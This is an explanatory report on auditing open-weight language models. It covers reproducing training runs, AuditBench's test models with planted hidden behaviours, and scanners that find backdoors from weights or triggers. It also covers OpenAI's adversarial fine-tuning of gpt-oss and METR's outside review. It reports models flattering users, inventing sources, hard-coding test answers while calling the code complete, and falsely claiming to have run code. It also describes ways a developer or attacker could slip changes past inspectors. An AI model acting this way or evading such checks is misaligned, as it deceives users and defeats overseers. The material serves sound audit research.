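Because of rounding, even a faithful repeat of a training run rarely gives identical weights. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

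The change to each weight at each step is a sum over the whole batch, which for the larger Olmo 3 model contains 8 million tokens. Many GPUs calculate parts of the sum at once, and the order in which the software combines them depends on how it divides the work and sometimes on which part finishes first. Ai2 changed how the work was divided during the run, when it moved from 512 to 1,024 GPUs after about nine and a half days. Over nearly 700,000 steps, even a difference in the last digit of one weight can grow.

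A retrained model can still perform very similarly to the original. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, retrained the smaller Olmo 3 model at Google, using Google's chips and software. Ai2's team is also credited, so the work was not fully independent. The retraining started from Ai2's untrained weights and repeated the first two stages, including all 1.41 million steps of the first. Because the software differed, the copy and the original agreed on the most likely next token only 98.75% of the time even before training. By the end of the first stage, the copy's training error matched Ai2's published curve, and the two models also matched on tests with text that neither had trained on.

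Those tests exposed a bug in the software that loaded the data. The bug had made the copy memorise text, so at one point it seemed to be better than Ai2's model. The researchers noticed the problem because the improvement over Ai2's published results looked too good.

However, similar test results are weak evidence that two runs were the same. Amirkhanyan and colleagues simplified the schedule that sets the size of each training step, and their results still matched. They also list their use of the public data mix as a simplification, which suggests that the mix differs slightly from the data Ai2 used for this model. If these two changes made no visible difference, a small undeclared one might not either.

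### Checking a training run piece by piece

An inspector can make a stricter check by repeating short stretches of training. The inspector loads a published checkpoint, trains on the declared data in the declared order until the next checkpoint, and compares the resulting weights with the published ones. Besides the starting weights, this requires the running averages of past gradients, which the training software uses in every step. Ai2's *Olmicro* collection includes this full training state.

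On the same hardware and software, with a fixed order of operations, the two sets of weights should be identical. Amirkhanyan and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when a machine failed during their run. They resumed from a saved checkpoint and repeated 127 steps, and the recorded error matched the original to three decimal places at every step. On different hardware, the inspector has to allow for rounding differences. One way is to repeat the stretch several times, measure how far apart the resulting weights are, and check whether the published checkpoint is within about the same distance of them.

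An inspector could afford to repeat short stretches of training. Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger model at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 1,000 steps of 8 million tokens each take about 1,130 GPU-hours, or roughly $2,300 at their price. An inspector could repeat 20 of the nearly 690 such stretches in the first stage for about $45,000. A university could repeat the whole first stage for the smallest Olmicro model in about a day on eight GPUs.

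If the developer departed from the declared run in m of its N stretches, an inspector who repeats k stretches chosen at random has a chance of about (1 − m/N)ᵏ of missing every altered one. With 20 repeats, that chance is about 12% if the developer altered 10% of the run, and 97% if the developer altered only one stretch. The inspector may do better by using the logs to first repeat stretches where the error jumps unusually. But a careful developer could spread a change over many stretches and keep each part smaller than the allowance for rounding.

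The inspector also has to check that the starting weights come from the declared random numbers, because a developer could have planted something in them. Ai2 ran the second stage for the 32-billion-weight model twice and merged the results, so the inspector would have to repeat the merge too. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat exactly because the model generates its own training text, so one different token can change the rest of an answer and the training that follows.

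Repeating the training run exactly does not show that the data is safe. If somebody had hidden a backdoor in the published data, the inspector would reproduce the backdoor too, and the weights would match. The pairs that made Olmo more compliant were in the declared data, and Goodfire found them by examining that data.

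## Searching published weights for hidden behaviour

Because Ai2 had published Olmo's training examples, Goodfire was able to trace the model's greater compliance with harmful requests to particular examples. Most developers publish only the weights, so someone who suspects that a model has behaviours missing from its model card has to search the model itself. They can experiment with its outputs, examine its internal activity or, if it was derived from another published model, study how the weights changed.

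Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary model does, so it is hard to tell how much a search has missed. Researchers therefore practise on "model organisms", models they have given a known unwanted behaviour.

### An AI investigator and 56 test models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the subject or the user. One model invents sources when asked for references on AI safety, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats other people normally.

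Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other against admitting the behaviour when asked.

The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the model under test, give it standing instructions and, depending on the experiment, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 set-ups and repeated every combination of model and set-up 16 times, for a total of more than 11,600 investigations.

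This scoring is generous because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The test also can't measure a false alarm rate, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour.

### Experiments with text

Ordinary chat is roughly what a customer gets through an API. Someone who has the weights also controls the exact sequence of tokens that the model continues, including the control tokens that mark who is speaking. This allows further black-box experiments:

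- Prefilling. The agent writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "The habit I try to hide is", and the model has to continue from there.
- User sampling. The model writes the user's next message instead of its own. A model that avoids a subject when it speaks as the assistant may still show what kind of user it met in training.
- Text completion. The agent drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain piece of text.
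- Petri. This separate auditing program tries 106 standard scenarios on the model, and the agent can read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues also built bulk versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results at once.

### Looking inside the network

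The white-box tools work on the model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next for every token.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activity, and each d is a feature, a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned from a large amount of text. For any one token, nearly all the amounts a are zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active. An inspector might then see that features labelled "AI governance" and "criticism of government" are active while the model answers a harmless question.

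A steering vector changes a model's internal activity when added to it. The researchers ran the model on an honest reply and a deceptive one, and subtracted one set of activity from the other to get a direction v. They added 0.75v to the activity while the model wrote, hoping it would answer more honestly. They made another vector by comparing replies that open like a confession with replies that open normally.

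The logit lens shows which tokens a language model would score highest if the network ended at an earlier layer. The model normally turns the activations after its last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the lens applies this same step to the activations after the earlier layer.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's internal activations as input and describe them in ordinary words.

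### What the agent found

| Set-up | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion in bulk | 58.0% |
| User sampling in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in bulk | 51.6% |
| Petri's summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion were no better than chat when used one input at a time. When used in bulk, they were the three best tools in the study, but mainly on models that had learned their hidden behaviours from documents. In those models, bulk text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours when the models had been trained less strongly not to admit them, and 82.6% when they had been trained more strongly. An inspector of a real model would not know how it had learned a hidden behaviour, and so would not know whether bulk text completion was well suited to finding it.

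The white-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 percentage points higher |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

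On the models in the last row, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of investigations on average, and no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

For some behaviours, though, a tool made a great difference. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion in bulk.

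User sampling in bulk, in which the model writes the user's part, exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. No white-box tool exposed it. The models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

### Why evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's results. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool; it never tried single-input text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words the model would probably have started with anyway.

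Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these investigations, its questions tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviour. Honesty steering often caused models to claim faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

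Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is also easier than working out an unknown one. When given impossible programming problems, one model hard-codes the expected test answers and presents the code as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

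People may be better at following up such hints. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. These success rates were measured with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, and a larger AI model might also do better with the same tools.

The quality of the tool matters too. Honesty steering was the worst tool in the first table. On the document-trained models, it had a success rate of 35% to 39%, compared with 42% to 44% for chat alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports about 83% to 91% on the same models, using a better-made honesty vector and applying it differently. It is therefore hard to conclude from AuditBench that white-box methods are inherently weaker.

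Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model, to get models to describe their own behaviour. They trained this single adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then attached it to the AuditBench models, which they had not used in training. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The 59% is not directly comparable with Sheshadri and colleagues' 58.0%, because the best earlier tool did worse in these experiments than in theirs. Training such an adapter requires a large collection of models made from the same base, which few inspectors will have.

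### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers plant hidden behaviours in models to test inspection tools, because they can score an inspection only if they know the right answer. Success on these models shows that a tool can find a planted behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the tool would find one that a model acquired by accident.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to inspect. They gave each model one behaviour through short, narrow training, which tends to leave a small, readable trace. A behaviour learned by accident may be spread more widely through the network. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 models of about a billion weights each, trained in seven ways. How easily interpretability tools could identify a behaviour depended strongly on the training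 method, the behaviour and the original model. When the researchers mixed the behaviour into realistic post-training, it was often harder to identify.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, making it a poor stand-in for a real one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should reliably show the planted behaviour and remain as capable as the original. Earlier studies usually measured the behaviour, but few fully checked whether the model could still chat as well as before.

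Sheshadri and colleagues also found one behaviour in AuditBench that they had not planned. In 20.3% of the 11,060 transcripts they scanned, a model went on past the end of its reply and made up the user's next message. Nearly all of these models had received the stronger training against admission. The researchers traced the problem to a bug that had put users' messages in place of replies in 11.2% of the training examples. They then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. They needed the training data to find the cause, although the transcripts alone were enough to notice the behaviour.

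Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for natural behaviours in published models. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the weights in an adapter change. Their idea is that a model which already has the behaviour will pick it up more easily than one that does not. They measure this as

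R = (behaviour after limited training) ÷ (behaviour after unrestricted training)

In a large search for unusual prompts, other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, R was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, from two models of similar size that do not.

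This is the best evidence here that such methods can detect natural behaviours, but the researchers already knew which ones to expect. An inspector has to think of a behaviour before preparing examples of it. Kane and colleagues also have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

Introspection adapters may have particular trouble with a behaviour that was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two of the AuditBench behaviours. With the adapter, a model described these behaviours in 22% and 26% of its answers if it had acquired them after the adapter's training, but in 8% and 10% if they were already in the model on which the adapter was trained.

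### How to read a change in the weights

The nearest thing to reviewing a code change is to subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

To make the billions of small differences readable, an inspector can use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table of numbers into simple patterns and puts the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

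In each pattern, v is the kind of input to which the change responds, u is what the change then adds to the output, and σ is its strength. The first few u's are the main directions of the change. The inspector can translate them into words by comparing each u with the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model stores for every token in its vocabulary. This works because the model scores possible next tokens by comparing its internal activity with the same vectors, and tokens whose vectors point the same way score highest.

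Suppose a layer has only four weights, and fine-tuning changes them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.9, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0 |
| Second row | −0.5, 0.7 | −0.1, 0.7 | 0.4, 0 |

The difference consists of a single pattern, with σ = 0.5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "invalid" with the vector (0.6, 0.8), "print" with (1, 0) and "test" with (0.8, −0.6). To score a token, the inspector multiplies each number in its vector by the corresponding number in u and adds the results. "Invalid" scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, "print" scores 0.6 and "test" scores 0. The fine-tuning has therefore mainly affected how the model writes "invalid". The inspector cannot yet tell whether the word has become more or less likely, because reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same ΔW.

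### A language model reviews the change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, applied this to a situation that companies may well face. A company pays a supplier to fine-tune a small coding model that it trusts. Some of the fine-tuned models contain a backdoor. If a secret phrase appears in the prompt, they write code that sends its web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

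A script summarises the weight change between two models on one page, without running any text through either. Half of the page lists the tokens that best fit the main directions of the change. The other half uses tokens from some example answers and lists, for each one, what the last layer now favours where the model is about to write it. On one backdoored model's page, a row shows that the change favours "invalid" where the model is about to write "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes does. Most of the other rows are noise.

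GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the example answers and the company's brief for the supplier, and judged whether the update did anything relevant to security that the company had not ordered. For comparison, Bulut gave GPT-6 Astra a page from a test that runs both models on six ordinary tasks, without the secret phrase, and lists the tokens that the update makes more likely.

| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running the models |
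|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

In all 40 cases in the first row, GPT-6 Astra also described the changed address correctly. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the address, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models, and when the brief permitted the new address, it flagged only one. The verdicts therefore depended on the evidence and on what the company had ordered, as they should in a code review. Users would still have to check many false alarms. If one update in 1,000 had such a backdoor, only about one flag in 27 would be correct.

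The language model may not be the most important part. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 from the same page, although it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights, and far better for adapters. It took only 12 runs, so a company would have little reason to rely on the weights alone.

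Bulut designed the page around this one backdoor, and it often failed on others. GPT-6 Astra flagged six of the 15 models that secretly sent an extra web request, none of the 12 that changed one character of the address and none of the eight that disabled an error check. The main experiment used a model with 270 million weights. In a small trial on models with a billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

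Bulut cites some evidence from larger models. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected models of 8 to 31 billion weights and could also run them. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 copies with a backdoor, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 ordinary public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. However, GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of them.

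### Finding the trigger word

Bulut's page can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the trigger by measuring how strongly the weight change reacts to each token. In the example above, suppose "ledger" reaches the layer as x = (1, 0) and "window" as (0, 1). For "ledger", multiplying ΔW by x gives (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. For "window", it gives zero, so the change reacts only to "ledger".

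In a real model, the tokens with the longest results are mostly not triggers. Much of the score comes from the base model, so two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the vocabulary in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its scores in pairs of clean fine-tunes:

z = (s − average clean score) ÷ spread of the clean scores

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest z of all 49,152 tokens. An inspector could then try likely phrases that contain it. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In three tests, the method found every trigger when it used the comparison and none when it did not.

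The same scores can flag a suspicious model. At first they wrongly flagged two of six clean models that Khilar had trained with a different step size. Once corrected for the overall size of the change, they flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The scores point to a trace of the trigger rather than to what makes it work, since the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights the method reads.

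Nobody has shown that the method works on models of a useful size. Khilar's largest model had half a billion weights. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion.

Bulut's and Khilar's methods also both need a trusted base model and clean fine-tunes of it. If the developer has not disclosed the model's lineage, the inspector first has to identify the base model, and a model trained from scratch does not have one.

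### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a backdoor in the weights a subtler problem than malware in a model file. The company's researchers built a scanner for such backdoors that does not need a base model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, as in user sampling. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their backdoor examples, so the trigger often appears in what they write.
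2. It collects the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model makes little use of the piece when it processes the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner combines the three in a weighted sum, L = γL₁ + δL₂ + ζL₃, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest L.
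4. It tries these ten on further questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these models themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed hostile phrase when triggered, and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level.

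The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often sets off the same behaviour. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. But the last step requires a measure of bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so someone looking for a different kind of backdoor would need a new measure.

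Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed triggers, but a backdoor may also respond to a subject or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The full scanner uses many more settings than this test did, but the result suggests that such a model produces little text that the scanner could use.

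Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, tried to recover backdoor triggers, such as the information that the year is 2028, from a model's internal activity. They assumed the inspector already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An inspector who knows what triggers a hidden behaviour may still not know how to disable that behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with one and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing certain other features.

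An inspector can easily confirm a scanner's positive result by typing in the possible trigger and seeing what happens. A negative result is much weaker evidence. The scanners are new, and Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, for some kinds of network, whoever constructs the weights can plant a behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect.

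## The outside review of gpt-oss before its weights were released

Outside review is most useful before release, because a developer cannot recall published weights or stop people from fine-tuning away the safeguards. But outsiders cannot download the weights at that stage, so they depend on what the developer chooses to show them.

OpenAI arranged an outside review in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models. heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that more safety tests were necessary. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has about 117 billion weights but fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a small company could run it.

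### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually tested whether the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker would not use the model as released. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, complains that Meta and DeepSeek had released models without visibly considering this problem.

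Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was not close to High in that area.

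The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This budget was generous, since OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b itself, or about $4.2 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3. The researchers trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They trained others to do as well as possible on biology or hacking tasks, and released none of these versions.

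They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but scored lower on the others and on the hacking tests. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

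OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The result is good evidence that an attacker using similar methods would not get much further, but it does not establish a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

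They also estimated marginal risk, the danger gpt-oss would add beyond what people could already do with other models. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open-weight model. Before OpenAI had finished, two more open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in its own comparisons. This lowered the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself was no safer. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could become dangerous without any one of them seeming to add much risk, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

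### What the reviewers received

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who studies the use of AI for hacking, to review its method. METR published its own account, from which most of the process is clear:

1. OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and the transcripts were for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the researchers had tried the method.
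2. The reviewers questioned the researchers at a meeting. The model card describes it as a one-hour session.
3. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Seven were about getting the best performance out of the model and six about further tests. One suggested a safeguard, and three asked for information.
4. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the recommendations. It then told METR which ones it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.
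5. METR read the published study, raised one of its concerns again and submitted its account to OpenAI for approval.

Because the review came early, the reviewers could influence the experiments as well as the write-up. But they had to base their recommendations on another model's results.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve the attempts to bring out dangerous capabilities or add tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made one recommendation about safeguards because an earlier version of these guidelines had included them.

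The time limit suited a company preparing a release, but it favoured tests that were quick to run. High capability in biology is defined by how much a model helps novices. The most direct test would be a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model, which would probably take much longer than 14 business days. OpenAI relied mainly on written questions, many of them harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

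### The six urgent recommendations

METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which the closed model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline (a score based on human experts' results). A mistake in the test could therefore have changed the conclusion about how close a model was to High.

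| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA | An earlier version had overstated performance; OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added such data |
| Show how results change with more computing at test time, in biology and cybersecurity | Did so for one test |
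| State the computing power, expertise and data that a low-resource attacker would have | Described its assumed attacker in the study |
| Report refusals before and after fine-tuning, separately from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds but published no clear criteria |

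METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. It understates what OpenAI did on the third, since the study also shows how hacking results change with more attempts. It is lenient on the fourth, since the attacker in the study has millions of dollars to spend and OpenAI left cost estimates for poorer attackers for later.

OpenAI reports that it responded to the review by replacing an out-of-date virology test and adding a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, based on 52 protocols that are not available online. No model, including o3, reached the indicator score OpenAI had set for the new test, the 80th percentile of 12 experts. The conclusion that these models fall short of experts in such work therefore no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone.

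The number of recommendations OpenAI adopted is less clear. METR's summary table adds up to eight adopted out of its 17, but METR also writes that OpenAI's model card gives the number as nine. The card does not give a figure for METR alone. It states that all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. METR may have misread the figure for urgent recommendations, or the ninth may be the recommendation that it considers partly addressed.

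Even then, the totals are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five, and adding those to METR's six urgent ones gives at most 11 urgent recommendations, not 12. OpenAI may have merged or split some of them, but readers cannot match the two lists.

OpenAI explains in the card why it rejected three urgent recommendations, which probably came from the other reviewers, since METR considers all six of its own at least partly addressed:

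- Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, in every test. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.
- Measure what an attacker could do by using a closed model for most of a task and gpt-oss for the parts the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would reveal little about malicious ones.

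The last reply is reasonable, but an attacker may well combine models in this way, and OpenAI's tests were unsuited to measuring how much that would help.

### The unpublished thresholds

OpenAI says it implemented the recommendation to clarify its criteria for High. METR disagrees, because OpenAI has not published which expert scores a model would have to exceed, or why. OpenAI told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, likely attackers, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the issue again after the study came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

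Preregistration means setting a standard before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to get the answer they prefer. Outsiders can confirm that the standard stayed the same only if someone outside the company saw it in advance. METR suggests that developers publish concrete thresholds, or at least show them to outside reviewers, before testing begins.

The argument for releasing gpt-oss depends on these thresholds. OpenAI reasoned that the fine-tuned model was below o3 overall and that o3 was below High. The reviewers could examine the comparison with o3, but not the standard OpenAI had used to judge o3. If a model had to beat the expert baselines on all four of the biology tests METR mentions to be High, o3 would be below High. If three were enough, o3 would be High, and a model slightly below o3 might be too. It is not known whether OpenAI used either rule.

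It is unclear what the 54% expert baseline for ProtocolQA measures. In the model card, OpenAI describes it as the experts' consensus score, whereas Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

OpenAI has a fair case for using judgement, because no set of written tests can settle how much a model would help an attacker. But it could still have published the scores that would have made it reconsider the release. METR's brief was to see that OpenAI stated and justified its thresholds clearly, and METR had not asked to decide whether they were right.

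### How independent the review was

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. It reports that this did not change its conclusions, but it also discloses that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request, which readers would not otherwise know. The passage compared the published study with the earlier draft as part of a discussion of OpenAI's response on the thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, as is common, but the passage was about the main point in dispute. Without it, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had written more about its criteria in the draft.

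OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. One requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and another classes the assessor's own work as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers all assessors payment, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. The payment terms reduce the pressure to reach a favourable verdict, but OpenAI could still block an unfavourable one, and outsiders might never learn that it had. METR's published criticism suggests that OpenAI did not block unfavourable findings in the gpt-oss review.

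METR did not repeat the experiments, assess the model's abilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not examine what might happen if, for example, a well-funded biology company retrained gpt-oss for its own research and published the result. OpenAI says it chose a methodology review because few outsiders have the equipment and expertise for such large experiments. Cost is a real obstacle, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about testing modified models on a large scale.

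Outsiders can test a fine-tuned model without doing the fine-tuning themselves. SecureBio did this for biology, using automated tests and manual attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI describes SecureBio's findings inconsistently. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model was below o3 in overall reliability and depth, but according to Wallace and colleagues, it performed about as well as o3 on average. A report by SecureBio itself, like METR's, would help resolve the inconsistency.

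OpenAI announced in *Introducing gpt-oss* that external experts had reviewed its methodology, which is accurate. In the model card, it goes further and describes the reviewers' task as to "review and validate" the method, but METR's account supports only the word "review".

### Proposals and releases in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 results soon became a poor guide to what open-weight models could do. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

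Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the circumstances. The most detailed proposal is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. They say worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before any open-weight release. They also say auditors need full access to the weights and internal activity, which METR did not have for gpt-oss. Under their proposal, models more capable than the best closed ones would need a third-party audit, and models well below that level would need only lighter checks.

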